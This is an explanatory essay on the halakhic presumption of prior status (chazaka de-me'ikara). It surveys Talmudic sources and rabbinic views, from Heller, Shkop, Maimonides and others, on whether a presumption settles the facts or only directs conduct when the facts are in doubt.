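# Whether chazaka establishes fact or only directs action in halakhic analysis

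## What is a presumption of prior status, and what is disputed about it?

In Jewish law (halakha), the presumption of prior status (Aramaic *chazaka de-me'ikara*) is the rule that people and courts treat a person or thing as still in its last known state until someone shows a change. Rabbis apply it to food, marriage, priestly descent and ritual purity. They disagree about whether it establishes what is true or only directs how people should act when nobody knows what is true.

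A case in the Mishnah, the law collection that rabbis compiled around the year 200, illustrates the rule (tractate Nazir 9:2). A man goes down into a cave to bathe in its pool, and people later find a corpse embedded in the cave floor. Contact with a corpse makes a person ritually impure, and nobody can tell whether the man came into contact with this one. If he was pure when he went down and only wanted to cool off, he is pure. If he went down to cleanse himself of an earlier corpse impurity, he is still impure. The two situations differ only in the man's status before he bathed.

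*Lesson 32*, Michael Avraham's lecture on this rule, explains the ruling's special background. The man is a nazirite, whose vow requires him to keep away from the dead. An old tradition spares a nazirite from starting his vow again if the corpse was one nobody had known about, but the rabbis gave that relief only to a man who was pure beforehand. The Mishnah, however, gives a general reason: whoever had a presumption of purity stays pure, and whoever had a presumption of impurity stays impure.

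The rabbis' ruling on the man who was only cooling off could mean that he did not become impure, or only that he may act as a pure man does while the matter stays unknown. The difference usually doesn't affect him, but it matters when a second ruling depends on the same fact or when someone asks him to swear to it.

### The word and its source

*Chazaka* has several other meanings; Avraham counts fifteen long entries under the word in the *Encyclopaedia Talmudit*. It can mean an act by which a buyer acquires land, or possession, since whoever holds disputed property keeps it until the claimant brings proof. It can also mean an assumption about how people behave, such as that debtors do not pay before the due date. Three repetitions can create a *chazaka*, as with an ox that counts as dangerous once it has gored three times. Reputation can also create one, so a man and a boy whom everybody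 takes for father and son count as father and son. The Netanya Regional Rabbinical Court's *Chazakat "Keruchin Acharehah" be-Verur Yahadut*, a ruling on proof of Jewish descent, cites later authorities who separate *chazaka* based on reputation from the presumption of prior status. In a case of prior status, somebody once knew how things stood and the doubt is whether they changed, whereas in a case of reputation nobody ever established the starting point, and the court takes it to be what everyone supposes.

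It is not always clear whether an assumption counts as a presumption of prior status. Avraham notes that many authorities classify the assumption that a person is upright this way, because he was fit at birth or on reaching adulthood and nobody has shown a change. Others call it an estimate that ordinary people are decent. The dispute over whether a presumption establishes fact or only directs action concerns prior status only, and "presumption" without qualification means a presumption of prior status.

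The source of this presumption is a discussion in the Babylonian Talmud, a record of rabbinic debate on the Mishnah. Hadran's *Chullin 10* gives the passage in Aramaic and English. The rabbis ask how anyone knows that a matter stays in its presumed state. Rabbi Shmuel bar Nachmani, in the name of Rabbi Yonatan, answers from Leviticus 14:38, in which a priest who has inspected a lesion on the walls of a house walks out to the entrance and quarantines the house for seven days. A lesion counts only if it reaches a minimum size, and this one might shrink below the minimum while he walks out. The verse still requires the quarantine, so he must be relying on the size he last saw.

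Rav Acha bar Ya'akov objected that the priest might have walked out backwards with his eyes on the wall. Abaye replied that walking backwards is not "going out", and that a lesion behind the door would be out of sight even then. Rava rejected the first reply, because the High Priest left the inner sanctuary backwards on the Day of Atonement and the Torah calls that going out. The Talmud then cites an older teaching against Rav Acha, that the quarantine is valid even if the priest went home and declared it from there. In the continuation of the passage on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, Rav Acha answers by imagining a row of men standing from one house to the other, each telling the next that the lesion is unchanged.

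This sounds far-fetched, but it shows exactly where the rule applies. A priest who never takes his eyes off the lesion, or who is at the end of a reliable chain of observers, has no doubt about it and needs no presumption. The rule covers the gap between the last observation and the decision, and Rav Acha objects that the verse may contain no such gap. The early authorities (rabbinic scholars of roughly the eleventh to fifteenth centuries) disagreed about how much he meant to reject. By Avraham's account, Rashi and Rabbeinu Gershom thought he rejected the rule itself, while Nahmanides, Rashba and Ran thought he accepted the rule and rejected only this proof of it.

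Maimonides found a reason for the rule of following presumptions in the Mishnah's case of the cave, even though the rule needs a verse. Harush (2021), in *Be-Geder Chazaka*, at first sight takes the need for a verse to mean that nobody would have reached the rule by reasoning, or followed presumptions across the law, if the Torah had not introduced it.

### Physical and status presumptions

A physical presumption (*chazakat ha-guf*) presumes that a physical state has not changed. In the standard example, the lesion was large enough when the priest looked at it, so it is presumed to be large enough when he reaches the door. A status presumption (*chazakat ha-din*) presumes that a legal status has not changed. If an impure man immerses in a ritual bath (mikveh) to become pure, and a doubt then comes up about whether the bath was valid, he keeps his impure status.

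Daniel Miller's *Chazakot* uses the case of a man immersing in a mikveh to distinguish the two kinds. The bath must hold at least forty *se'ah* (a Talmudic measure of volume) of water, and it was full when someone measured it earlier. Under the physical presumption, the bath was still full when the man went in, so he came out pure. Under the status presumption, the man is still impure. Only the physical presumption bears directly on the point in doubt, the amount of water, since the man's condition yesterday has nothing to do with the water level today.

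This makes it harder to see how the priest's lesion, a physical matter, can be the source for both. Avraham reports that two works by later authorities (scholars since the fifteenth century), *Chut ha-Meshulash* and *Chelkat Yoav*, deny that status presumptions can be learned from it, because they are weaker. Shimon Shkop, one of the two main figures in the dispute, agreed that status presumptions are weaker but thought the verse could still support them.

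### Other ways of deciding a doubt

Presumption is one tool among several, and the argument about its nature is largely an argument about which of the others it resembles.

Under Torah law, the word of two witnesses settles a matter (Deuteronomy 19:15), and Ezra Zanger, in *Be-Inyan Chezkat ha-Guf ve-Chezkat Avhata*, an essay on two kinds of chazaka, ranks their testimony above every other means of settling a doubt. One witness is enough in ritual matters, such as whether food is permitted. On the same page as its discussion of the priest, the Talmud accepts a slaughterer's own word that he checked his knife, which must have no notches. Rabbi Yochanan explained that the knife is shown to a scholar out of respect for the scholar.

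Majority (*rov*) is the rule that a doubtful case is treated as belonging to the more common kind. If nine shops in a town sell kosher meat and one does not, Torah law permits someone who finds a piece of meat to treat it as coming from one of the nine. The Talmud discusses majority right after presumption, and the rabbis there are surprised that anyone asks for its source, since the instruction to follow the majority is explicit in the Torah (Exodus 23:2). When majority and presumption conflict, majority generally prevails.

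If none of these tools is available, people treat a doubt about Torah law strictly and a doubt about rabbinic law leniently. Maimonides held that the strictness about Torah law is a rabbinic addition, and that the Torah on its own would permit what is doubtful. Rashba (Solomon ibn Aderet, of thirteenth-century Barcelona) held that the Torah requires the strictness.

Nahmanides, whom Avraham cites, observed that a presumption leading to strictness would hardly need a verse to authorize it, because people would have to be strict in a case of doubt anyway. The verse matters when the presumption leads to leniency, since the presumption then displaces that rule. Avraham points out, however, that the priest's presumption leads to quarantine, which is the strict result. The Talmud's reasoning must rest on the assumption that the priest would have had to be lenient without the presumption, so that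 it changes the outcome there too.

### Clarification and rule of conduct

The later authorities sort these tools into two kinds. A clarification (*birur*) is a rule or piece of evidence that establishes the facts. A rule of conduct (*hanhaga*) directs action while the facts remain in doubt.

Two witnesses who testify that they saw a man touch a corpse provide a clarification, because the court then holds that he touched it and no doubt remains. Strictness in doubt is only a rule of conduct. Someone who follows it by declining to eat a doubtful piece of meat has learned nothing about the meat.

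Majority is harder to classify as clarification. One shop in ten sells forbidden meat, so the finder may well be eating some. Miller still counts majority as a kind of clarification, though he says it falls short of proof. Clarification must then mean that the law accepts the rule's answer as an answer about the facts, on grounds that have some bearing on them, even if the answer is uncertain. Elchanan Wasserman, a Lithuanian talmudist of the early twentieth century, counted majority as clarification but not presumption. As Zanger reports him, people follow a majority because it makes sense to, and it clarifies reality and removes the doubt, whereas they follow a presumption because the Torah decrees it, and the doubt remains.

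Wasserman's contrast combines two separate questions: whether the rule gives any reason to believe that the facts are one way rather than the other (its ground), and whether any doubt remains once someone has applied it (its effect). A rule might offer no evidence about the water in the bath and still settle the matter for every legal purpose. Some scholars think that presumption is such a rule, which would make it a resolution at the level of law. Many of the arguments between the two main camps are easier to follow once it is clear whether a writer is discussing ground or effect.

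Inspecting a presumption doesn't show which category it belongs to, so the disputants look for cases in which the categories would lead to different rulings. They rely mostly on five kinds of case.

- **Consistency.** An animal may have had a defect that makes it forbidden (a *treifa*), and its owner has already sold half of it. If the rule that permits the first half settles the fact, it settles it for the second half too, since both came from one animal. If it only directs conduct, a rabbi could in principle permit one half and forbid the other.
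- **Further inference.** The bath was full at the last measurement, and a man has immersed in it. Someone who holds that the bath *was* full can go on to conclude that the man is pure, and then that he did not defile what he touched. Someone who holds only that people may use the bath needs a separate reason for each further step.
- **Testimony.** A man knew a woman as unmarried last year and has heard nothing since. May he come to court and testify that she is unmarried? A witness is supposed to report what he knows, and it is not obvious that a rule about how to act gives him any knowledge.
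- **Oath.** The same man might have to swear to it. A false oath is a grave offence, so the question becomes whether he may stake an oath on something that only a presumption supports.
- **Punishment.** Acting on a doubt is one thing when the result is an uneaten meal and another when it is a flogging or an execution. A court that punishes on a presumption seems to be treating it as fact.

The Talmud's ruling that courts punish on the strength of *chazakot* (the plural of chazaka) does not by itself show that a court may punish on a presumption of prior status when there is a live doubt. Sefaria's *Maggid Mishneh on Mishneh Torah, Forbidden Intercourse 1.20*, a commentary on Maimonides' code, cites the ruling from tractate Kiddushin (80a), under which courts give lashes, and stone and burn offenders. The commentary is discussing a case of family relationship, where the chazaka comes from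 reputation. Avraham argues that such a chazaka is a real claim about the world, because nobody has any reason to doubt what everyone accepts.

### The main disputants

Two books, published more than a century apart, are central to the discussion. Aryeh Leib Heller (about 1745–1812), a rabbi in Galicia, wrote *Shev Shema'tata* ("seven passages"), first printed in 1804. Its seven sections all deal with doubt. The second covers physical presumption and possession, the third covers whether a thing's earlier or present known state takes priority, the fourth covers majority, and the sixth compares presumption with the word of a single witness. Heller states a principle, tests it against one Talmudic passage after another, and narrows it wherever it doesn't fit.

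Shimon Shkop (1860–1939) taught for eighteen years at the yeshiva (Talmudic academy) of Telz in Lithuania and headed the one in Grodno from 1920. He published *Sha'arei Yosher* ("gates of uprightness") in 1925. He based it partly on Heller's book and argues with Heller throughout. Its second gate is about presumption.

The usual summary is that Heller treats presumption as clarification and Shkop treats it as a rule of conduct. Zanger retells an argument that supports the claim about Heller. It concerns a *mamzer*, the child of an adulterous or incestuous union, whom the Torah bars from marrying most other Jews. The rabbis found in the Torah permission for a doubtful mamzer to marry, which seems redundant if Maimonides was right that the Torah permits doubtful things in general. *Penei Yehoshua* (eighteenth century) answered that this permission is broader than usual and holds even when a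 majority points towards prohibition. *Pri Chadash* (seventeenth century) had extended it to cases with a contrary presumption, using the example of a woman whose divorce was of doubtful validity and who then had a child by another man. She is presumed to be still married, which would make the child a mamzer, but *Pri Chadash* let the child marry as a doubtful case.

Heller objected that when a majority or a presumption points towards prohibition, the case is no longer one of doubt, so a permission for doubtful cases cannot apply to it. He did count the child of the doubtful divorce as a doubtful mamzer, but his reason was that the doubt about the divorce had already weakened the presumption that the woman was married. Zanger suggests that the two sides disagreed about the nature of the rules. On this reading, Heller held that majority and presumption both clarify reality and remove the doubt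 completely, while *Penei Yehoshua* held that both only guide conduct and the doubt stays. Zanger then doubts his own suggestion, because it has each side treating the two rules alike, and Wasserman had shown good reason to separate them.

Zanger reports Heller's objection that once a presumption applies, no doubt is left for the permission to apply to. This objection does not imply that Heller thought a past state was evidence of a present one. Avraham concludes that Heller cannot have meant this, since he discusses majority and presumption together, and the two could hardly clarify facts in the same way. On Avraham's reading, Heller wanted to keep rulings coherent and treated the doubt as resolved only in law. Avraham adds that Heller contradicts himself elsewhere in the book.

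Others have argued more directly for clarification. Miller ascribes to *Netivot ha-Mishpat*, by Heller's contemporary Jacob of Lissa, the view that presumption is a kind of clarification. Miller argues against this view on the grounds that a status presumption clarifies nothing, as the case of the man in the doubtful bath shows. Physical presumptions have the same source as status presumptions, the case of the priest and the lesion, so he concludes that they clarify nothing either and that both kinds only determine how a court should act.

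The second step is weak because two rules can share a source without working in the same way. Zanger approaches the same problem from the opposite direction. He reads Heller as giving physical presumption the force of a clarification, above all other presumptions, and then asks how the rabbis could have learned the weaker kind from a case of the stronger. Avraham reports Shkop's answer that once the Torah has taught that a presumption can remove a doubt, there is no reason to confine the lesson to physical states. This answer is surprising because the usual summary places Shkop among those who hold that a presumption directs conduct and leaves the doubt in place.

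## Is a past state evidence about the present one?

Shkop's answer rests on what the Torah taught and leaves open whether the rule has any other support. Writers have given four reasons for following a presumption. One is that the rule is a scriptural decree (*gezerat ha-katuv*), a law that people keep because it is in the Torah, without knowing a reason for it. Another is that things usually stay as they are. Maimonides argued that possibilities are endless, so without the rule nobody could settle anything. Micha Berger, a present-day writer on Jewish thought, argues that people experience a thing as they last knew it and that the law deals with the world as people experience it.

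A presumption would be a clarification in the ordinary sense only if it rested on the tendency of things to stay as they are, because only that tendency gives a reason to believe that the earlier state still holds. Berger's argument could make a presumption a clarification in a looser sense, if the facts that matter to the law are the facts as people experience them.

### States that persist

Suppose someone measured a mikveh on Sunday and found it full, nobody refills it, and each day it has a 1% chance of leaking below the minimum. The chance that it is still full is 99% after one day and 0.99^7, or about 93%, after seven. The old measurement is therefore good evidence about the water today. The strength of that evidence depends on how quickly such things change and how long ago somebody looked. At the same daily rate, the chance that the mikveh is still full falls below one half after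 69 days.

The priest's lesion is a much stronger case, because he needs only a moment to reach the door. If the chance that the lesion shrinks below the minimum is 1% a day, the chance that it does so in a given minute is less than one in 100,000. If the verse taught only that the priest may ignore so small a risk, it would add little to common sense.

The Tosafists, French and German commentators on the Talmud mainly of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, saw this limitation. Yishai Engelman quotes them in *Hagdarat ha-Safek ve-Yesod Din Halicha Achar Chazaka*, a Hebrew essay on what counts as a doubt. They asked how the verse could justify following a presumption when there is a positive sign of change. Their examples included a slaughterer who later finds a notch in his knife, and two people whom the law declares pure even though one of them has certainly become impure and nobody knows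 which. They answered that the law of the house covers such cases too, because the people who entered the house during the quarantine do not become pure retroactively if the priest returns after seven days and finds that the lesion has shrunk.

In that case the presumption can hold even when it is probably false. Suppose a visitor enters the house at the end of the sixth day, and on the seventh the priest finds that the lesion is too small. At the same rate of 1% a day, the lesion is almost equally likely to have shrunk on any of the seven days, so the chance that it shrank on the last day, after the visitor came in, is about 14%. The visitor stays impure, although the lesion had most likely shrunk before he arrived. If the Tosafists were right about this law, persistence cannot be the reason for it.

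A child's status as a minor is another hard case for persistence, since every child who lives long enough outgrows it. The early authorities disagreed about states that are bound to change. According to Engelman, several held that such a state creates no presumption at all, while the Tosafists still followed it when the doubt was evenly balanced. The first position is what one would expect if people follow presumptions because things tend to stay the same. The second is harder to explain that way, at least when the child is near the age of majority.

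### The thrown divorce document

A man divorces his wife by giving her a document. In a case the Talmud discusses, he throws it to her, and she is divorced only if it lands nearer to her than to him. Nobody knows which of them it landed nearer to. She is presumed to be still married.

Suppose that when the document left his hand, it was equally likely to land near her or near him. Her earlier marriage does not change those odds, because she was certainly married before the throw wherever the document landed. A fact that is equally probable on both possibilities is not evidence for either, so the chance that she is still married is one half. Avraham Erlanger used this case in his Talmud commentary *Birkat Avraham* to argue that a presumption cannot be a clarification. As Engelman quotes him, Erlanger asked whether anyone would really say that a divorce document presumably did not fall close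 to the woman.

The document case differs from the bath case because people know of a particular event that may have changed things. Someone who knows only that the bath was full on Sunday has to rely on how often baths leak. Once people know the document was thrown, they have to ask where it landed, and the general rate at which marriages end no longer helps. Engelman similarly distinguishes a presumption that nothing has disturbed from one that faces a real reason to suspect a change. He accepts that an undisturbed presumption settles the matter, since every sensible person goes on as before when nothing seems to have happened, but the hard question is why anyone should follow a disturbed one.

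This solution does not fit the law, which does not use probability to divide cases between clarification and conduct. Before Passover, Jews search their homes for leaven, which the Torah forbids them to keep during the festival. The Talmud (Pesachim 9a) considers a weasel that someone saw carrying leaven into a house. The weasel has probably eaten it, but Rava required the householder to search, because a doubt does not displace a certainty. The Tosafists explained that Rava's principle holds even when the earlier state has probably changed. Engelman compares this case with one in which a man throws a woman a betrothal gift and nobody knows where it fell. He points out that the weasel is more likely to have eaten the leaven than the woman is to be betrothed. The law nevertheless treats the leaven as certainly there and the betrothal as a doubt. In his account, this is because someone saw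 the man throw the gift, but nobody saw the weasel eat.

Rashba's ruling on cheese raises the same difficulty. A slaughterer finds that a cow was a treifa, and its owner has cheese made from milk it gave days earlier. If the defect could have arisen just before the slaughter, Rashba permitted the cheese, on the presumption that the cow was sound when it gave the milk. If the defect was an adhesion, which takes time to form, he forbade the cheese, because the cow had certainly stopped being sound at some unknown point before the day of slaughter. Engelman notes that the odds are much the same in both cases, since a defect is very unlikely to have arisen in the last moments before slaughter. He concludes that Rashba was concerned with whether the discovery disturbs the presumption about the earlier days. Later authorities found the ruling difficult, and Engelman presents his explanation as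 new.

Shkop's account of injured animals also relies on continuity rather than probability. Rabbeinu Yonah of Gerona and his students were strict whenever there was an even doubt whether an animal was a treifa, although the animal had been healthy. According to Engelman, Shkop explained that something has certainly happened to the animal's body, and the only doubt is whether the injury is bad enough to make the meat forbidden. With the thrown document, by contrast, it is possible that nothing has changed, because if it fell near the husband, the woman is exactly as she was. On this explanation, a presumption can decide an even doubt as long as one of the two possibilities leaves the old state intact, and that condition could hold whether the chance of change was 5% or 50%.

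### A decree and what it might command

If the past state is no evidence in a case like the thrown document, the simplest explanation for following it is that the Torah commands it. Hillel Treivish held this view in *Avodat ha-Kohen*, where he wrote that a presumption is only a scriptural decree to treat what is doubtful as certain, whereas a real certainty is certain in itself. He used this distinction to explain why the leaven in the weasel's case outweighs even a likely doubt, while an ordinary presumption would not.

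Calling the rule a decree explains its basis but leaves its effect open, and Erlanger saw two possibilities in the case of the thrown document. The Torah might require people to judge as if they had learned that the document fell near the husband, so that everything else that depends on that fact follows too. Or it might require them only to keep treating the woman as married, without deciding where the document fell. Neither version gives any evidence about where it fell. But the first would still produce many of the results of a clarification, so a later authority who draws those results from a presumption need not have believed that the past is evidence about the present.

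Engelman finds the first version hard to understand because it requires people to act as if they had learned something they have not. He proposes that the Torah tells them to disregard the doubt. People already ignore the bare possibility that a bath has leaked, and the decree extends this to cases where something really has happened. This explains why the rule looks like common sense in some cases and arbitrary in others. But the verse about the priest only gives an instruction to quarantine a house, and its wording does not favour ignoring the doubt over deciding it.

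The view that the rule is only a decree also has difficulties. By a common maxim, people may not extend a law that has no known reason beyond what the Torah introduced. The priest's case concerns the size of a lesion, yet the rabbis apply presumptions to marriage, priestly descent and food, and they argue about the limits in terms of what makes sense. For example, Judah Rosanes, an Ottoman rabbi of around 1700, refused in *Mishneh la-Melekh*, his commentary on Maimonides' code, to apply a presumption when the facts are clear and the doubt is about the law itself. As Avraham reports the argument, Rosanes asked whether we can use a presumption to learn what God taught Moses at Sinai.

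Rosanes' question seems to rest on the assumption that a presumption provides information in other cases. Avraham objects that it provides none there either, because a man's earlier impurity has no more to do with whether he touched a corpse than with what Moses heard. The objection is sound for the corpse and the thrown document, but weaker for the bath, where Sunday's measurement does bear on the water level a week later. Rosanes' argument therefore has some force for undisturbed presumptions, but loses most of it for disturbed ones.

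### Possibilities without end

The Mishnah gives *she-raglayim la-davar*, literally "for the matter has feet", as the reason for its ruling on the man in the cave. Hadran's *Nazir 63* translates this as a basis for the matter and explains that it is reasonable for people and things to keep their presumed status. The phrase suggests that the rabbis of the Mishnah saw some sense in the rule, though commentators have disagreed about how much.

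Ovadiah of Bartenura, a fifteenth-century Italian commentator, thought the phrase merely explains why the old tradition about nazirites covers only a man who was pure when he went into the pool. In *Tosafot Yom Tov*, a seventeenth-century commentary, Yom-Tov Lipmann Heller objected that the phrase would then add nothing, because the Mishnah has already stated that the pure stay pure and the impure stay impure. Avraham defends Bartenura by arguing that someone might have thought the tradition was strong enough to help even a man who went in impure, and the phrase gives a reason to restrict it. But that reason only helps to limit a special rule, and would not be enough by itself to establish the rule of presumption.

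Maimonides, in his commentary on the Mishnah, took the phrase as a reason for following presumptions in general. He wrote that "the issue would continue without end if we were to follow possibilities". Once people have established a state, they leave it in place until something clear removes it, and a mere doubt is not enough. Lipmann Heller developed the argument by saying that anyone who claims that perhaps the thing has changed must allow that perhaps it has not, and then nothing can ever be firm. Drawing on the Mishnah's image, he described a possibility as something with feet that never stops walking.

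This argument from need gives people a reason to have a rule, but no reason to think that a man who came to cool off is less likely to have touched the corpse than one who came to purify himself. Whether either man touched a corpse embedded in the pool's floor depends on where he put his feet, yet the one who came to cool off is ruled pure and the other impure. If the corpse was floating on the water, even the man who came to cool off is impure. OU Torah's *Not Every Form of Corpse Impurity*, a summary of Maimonides' code, explains that he most likely touched it. Unlike the ruling on the embedded corpse, that explanation rests on an estimate of what happened. Avraham therefore reads Maimonides as giving a rule of conduct with a reason behind it.

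Avraham also raises the main objection to the argument, which is that Jewish law already has rules for doubt. If a man may have touched a corpse, a rabbi could follow the rule of strictness and declare him impure. This might inconvenience him, but the law could still function.

The argument works much better when nothing has raised a doubt. A person holding a palm branch for the festival of Sukkot could always wonder whether it is some similar plant. A boy whom everyone believes to be of age might be younger, and a man's supposed father might not be his father. Being strict would not help, because people would have to be strict about everything, and being strict about one of these doubts often means being lenient about another. Maimonides is right that nobody could live like that. But a corpse in the floor of the pool is a definite reason for doubt, and it raises only one.

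An argument by Elchanan Wasserman, which Engelman quotes in another connection, strengthens the objection. Under the laws of purity, a doubt about impurity that arises in a private place makes a person impure, despite his presumption of purity. If every possibility counted as a doubt, everyone who entered a house would become impure, since there might be an unknown grave under the floor. Nobody holds this, and Wasserman concluded that there is no doubt in such a case. People can therefore dismiss idle possibilities even where presumptions have no force, so the need to dismiss them does not show that anyone needs presumptions for real doubts.

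Avraham replies that the ordinary rules of doubt apply only where there is no other reasoned way of deciding, and that a presumption is such a way, so the question of strictness never comes up. He thinks Maimonides and Lipmann Heller must have meant this, since they offered their reason in a case of real doubt. Maimonides' wording partly supports this reading, because he wrote without qualification that a thing does not lose its presumption when a doubt comes up.

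If there is a good reason to follow presumptions, the reply explains why they come before strictness, but it doesn't supply that reason. The endlessness of possibilities cannot be the reason, since strictness would end the matter in the cave just as well. Avraham acknowledges that the reason is missing and offers a theory of legal reasons to supply it, in which changing a status needs a justification and leaving it alone does not. That theory may be right, but it goes well beyond what Maimonides wrote. Engelman reads Maimonides more cautiously, calling the argument simple and clear for undisturbed presumptions but thinking that disturbed ones still need an explanation.

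### The world as last experienced

In Aspaqlaria's *Halakhah and Phenomenology*, a post on presumptions, Berger describes leaving a room where someone is sitting with a book and finding him eight hours later in the same chair with the same book. One naturally assumes he is still reading, and only afterwards, if at all, considers that he could have got up and come back shortly before. Berger argues that Jewish law addresses the world as people experience it, because its purpose is to shape the people who live by it, and objective facts that nobody can experience do little to shape them. On this view, a thing's last known state remains its legal state until somebody experiences something different.

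In one of Berger's examples, a slaughterer uses a knife that somebody checked earlier, doesn't check it again, and then loses it. The meat is still kosher because the last person to examine the knife found it smooth. Berger contrasts this with a *chazaka* about human behaviour, such as the assumption that nobody sins without something to gain from it. He groups such assumptions with majority, as rules of thumb about which possibility is more likely. A presumption of prior status, in his account, is a rule against reopening a question that someone's experience has already answered, and it involves no weighing of possibilities.

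Few people sit in a chair for eight hours without getting up, so the natural assumption that the reader in the example has been there all along is probably false. If the law follows that assumption anyway, it cannot be because the assumption is reliable evidence. Berger accepts this, and his view has the advantage of explaining why the odds matter so little in cases like Rashba's cheese.

It is less convincing for the thrown document. Someone who watches a man throw a divorce document and cannot see where it lands is unsure whether the woman is still married, rather than continuing to experience her as married. Berger writes that people assume no change only until they have a reason to believe otherwise, and seeing the document thrown is at least a reason to wonder. Berger could answer that wondering is not yet a new perception, and that the last clear perception should hold until another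 replaces it. This may be a sensible legal rule, but the psychology of the man with the book no longer supports it.

### Why the rule needed a verse

The rabbis of the Talmud sometimes reject a proof from the Torah because they consider ordinary reasoning enough. Avraham cites an example from tractate Bava Kamma (46b), where Rabbi Shmuel bar Nachmani, who also derived the rule of presumption from the priest and the house, offered a verse to show that a claimant must prove his case. Rav Ashi asked why anyone needed a verse, since the person in pain obviously goes to the doctor. If the rabbis had thought the case for following presumptions equally obvious, they might have called the proof from the priest unnecessary too.

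This is some evidence that they did not think reasoning sufficient, but it does not show that the rule has no basis in fact. The Torah also states the rules about two witnesses and about majority, and nobody infers that testimony is not evidence about the facts. A verse may be necessary because the reasoning, though good, leaves some risk. The bath that was full a week ago has a 7% chance of being too low. Someone has to decide whether a person may take that chance with a Torah law, because the probability alone does not settle it.

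Nahmanides' view that the verse matters when a presumption leads to leniency fits this well. In the case of the divorce document, the presumption that the woman is married forbids her to marry anyone else, as strictness in doubt would anyway. But if a man throws a betrothal gift to a single woman and nobody knows where it fell, the presumption that she is single would, taken by itself, leave her free to marry another man, though there may be an even chance that she is already betrothed. The verse then has to override the duty to be strict, even though the odds don't favor leniency. Nahmanides' point explains what the verse adds but doesn't settle whether the past is evidence, because leniency would require the verse whether the risk was 7% or 50%.

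In the priest's own case, where the presumption leads to strictness, Avraham suggests two reasons the priest might otherwise have had to treat the house as pure. One is that the house was certainly pure before the lesion appeared, and a doubt does not displace a certainty. The other is that doubts about impurity have special rules. The first reason comes close to using one presumption to explain why another needed a verse.

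If Rav Acha bar Ya'akov rejected only the proof from the priest, he must have had some other basis for the rule. According to Avraham, Maharsha (Samuel Eidels, a Polish commentator who died in 1631) thought the basis was an oral tradition going back to Sinai. Avraham finds this forced because Rav Acha mentions no such tradition. He proposes that Rav Acha thought the rule followed from plain reasoning and needed no source, though Rav Acha doesn't mention any such reasoning either.

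## How does a presumption behave when other evidence is present?

People usually know more than the last known state of the thing in question. A witness may report that it has changed, or such changes may be common. If a presumption were simply evidence, it would outweigh weaker evidence and be outweighed by stronger evidence. Jewish law departs from that pattern in several places, and later authorities have used these cases to argue about what a presumption is.

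### Preventing a doubt and deciding one

Harush points out that someone who follows a presumption could be declining to raise a doubt, because he knew how matters stood a moment ago and nothing has happened to make him wonder. Or he could already be in doubt and be using the earlier state to decide. The priest who walks from the lesion to the door seems to be declining to raise a doubt.

If presumptions only keep doubts from arising, they have nothing to clarify and can't help anyone who is actually in doubt. This affects the dispute over whether presumptions establish fact or only direct conduct, since clarifications and rules of conduct are both ways of dealing with a doubt.

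Meir Eisenstadt, a rabbi of the early eighteenth century, came close to that view in his responsa *Panim Me'irot*. Harush reports that he held that people do not follow a presumption when a doubt is evenly balanced. His proof was a Talmudic ruling about a convert (Chullin 134a). Jews must set aside a portion of their dough for the priests, but non-Jews do not have to. If nobody knows whether a convert made his dough before or after he converted, he has to set the portion aside, although he was exempt until he converted. Rashi explained that people do not rely on a presumption here because the sin involved is punishable by death. His reason concerns grave sins, however, so people might still rely on presumptions in evenly balanced doubts about lesser matters.

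Joseph Trani (1568–1639), known as the Maharit, proposed a different limit. To betroth a woman, a man gives her something of value and declares that she is betrothed to him. In a case in tractate Kiddushin, the man gave the item but the woman made the declaration, and it is doubtful whether the betrothal is valid. Isaac Alfasi, an eleventh-century codifier, ruled that she needs a divorce. Ran asked why the presumption that she is unmarried did not apply, and how this case differed from any other doubt.

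Trani answered that people can restore a thing to its presumed state only if nothing has already weakened the presumption. This woman had held out her hand and accepted the gift. He wrote that she left the class of unmarried women at that moment, so her earlier status could not settle the later doubt about the wording.

He applied the same reasoning to a case where a man certainly threw a woman a betrothal gift, but one witness says it landed nearer to her and another says it landed nearer to him. The Tosafists ruled that she may not marry someone else, but if she has already done so, she need not leave her husband. Trani took this to be Torah law and not just rabbinic caution. He also had to explain why the priest's lesion is different, since someone may later find that it has shrunk. He answered that people can suppose it shrank only just then, so the discovery doesn't cast doubt on its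 earlier state.

Aryeh Leib Heller attacked this argument in *Avnei Milu'im* (27:18), his commentary on the marriage laws. He wrote that nobody had ever heard of a doubtful prohibition in which Torah law forbids an act beforehand but accepts it afterwards, because such distinctions are always rabbinic. He also cited the Tosafists' answer that the lesion found to be too small after a week is a case with a serious sign of change. If the presumption in that case, the source of the whole rule, is weakened too, weakness cannot be what disqualifies the woman's presumption.

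Harush first defends Trani. He argues that a small lesion on the seventh day shows only its condition that day, and that the Torah's rule may be meant to keep people from doubting yesterday's state because of today's discovery. It would then still be a rule against raising doubts. But he finds this defence hard to maintain, because the Tosafists compared the lesion with a case in which the law declares two people pure although one of them is certainly impure, so each has a real doubt. Harush concludes that the rule covers people with good reason to doubt, and that it is a rule of conduct.

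Heller's objection is strong for anyone who accepts the Tosafists' reading of the lesion, but Trani had read it differently. If the Tosafists are right, presumptions do decide doubts, but they might do so by settling the facts rather than only by directing conduct. The case of the two people gives some support to the view that they only direct conduct, because no account of the facts could make both people pure.

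It can be hard to tell whether a doubt has arisen at all. In a case in Chullin, a wolf carries off the intestines of a slaughtered animal and brings them back with holes in them. If the animal had such a hole while it was alive, it was a treifa. The rabbis do not worry that the wolf bit exactly where there was already a hole. Engelman quotes Rashba's explanation that the holes can be attributed to something at hand, while nothing at hand points to a prohibition. The holes alone would raise a doubt, but the wolf's teeth explain them so well that hardly any doubt remains.

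### One witness

One witness is enough in ritual matters, but not against a presumption. Raphael Fuchs (2012), in *When Is A Single Witness Believed?*, a newspaper column on Jewish law, explains that the Tosafists derived the rule that one witness is enough from the law of a menstruating woman, who counts seven days by herself before she immerses and whose word about the count others accept.

Jacob Joshua Falk, the eighteenth-century author of *Penei Yehoshua*, saw a difficulty with the view that a presumption defeats one witness because it is better evidence. One witness is believed even against a majority, and a majority defeats a presumption. If the three differed only in strength, one witness should therefore defeat a presumption.

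According to Harush, Falk's solution was that a presumption defeats a single witness only if nothing but his testimony puts it in doubt. Falk considered such a presumption stronger than a majority. If there is already room for doubt, people rely on the witness. A majority always leaves room for doubt because it has a minority, and the witness is only identifying the thing in question as part of that minority.

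Akiva Eger (1761–1837) similarly suggested that one witness may fail against a presumption only when he reports a change that nobody would otherwise have suspected. His examples were a witness who says that the owner of a heap of grain has separated the priests' share from it, and one who says that a woman's husband has died. There would be no doubt without the witness, so he is trying to create one. Eger thought that people might believe the witness once a doubt exists for some other reason.

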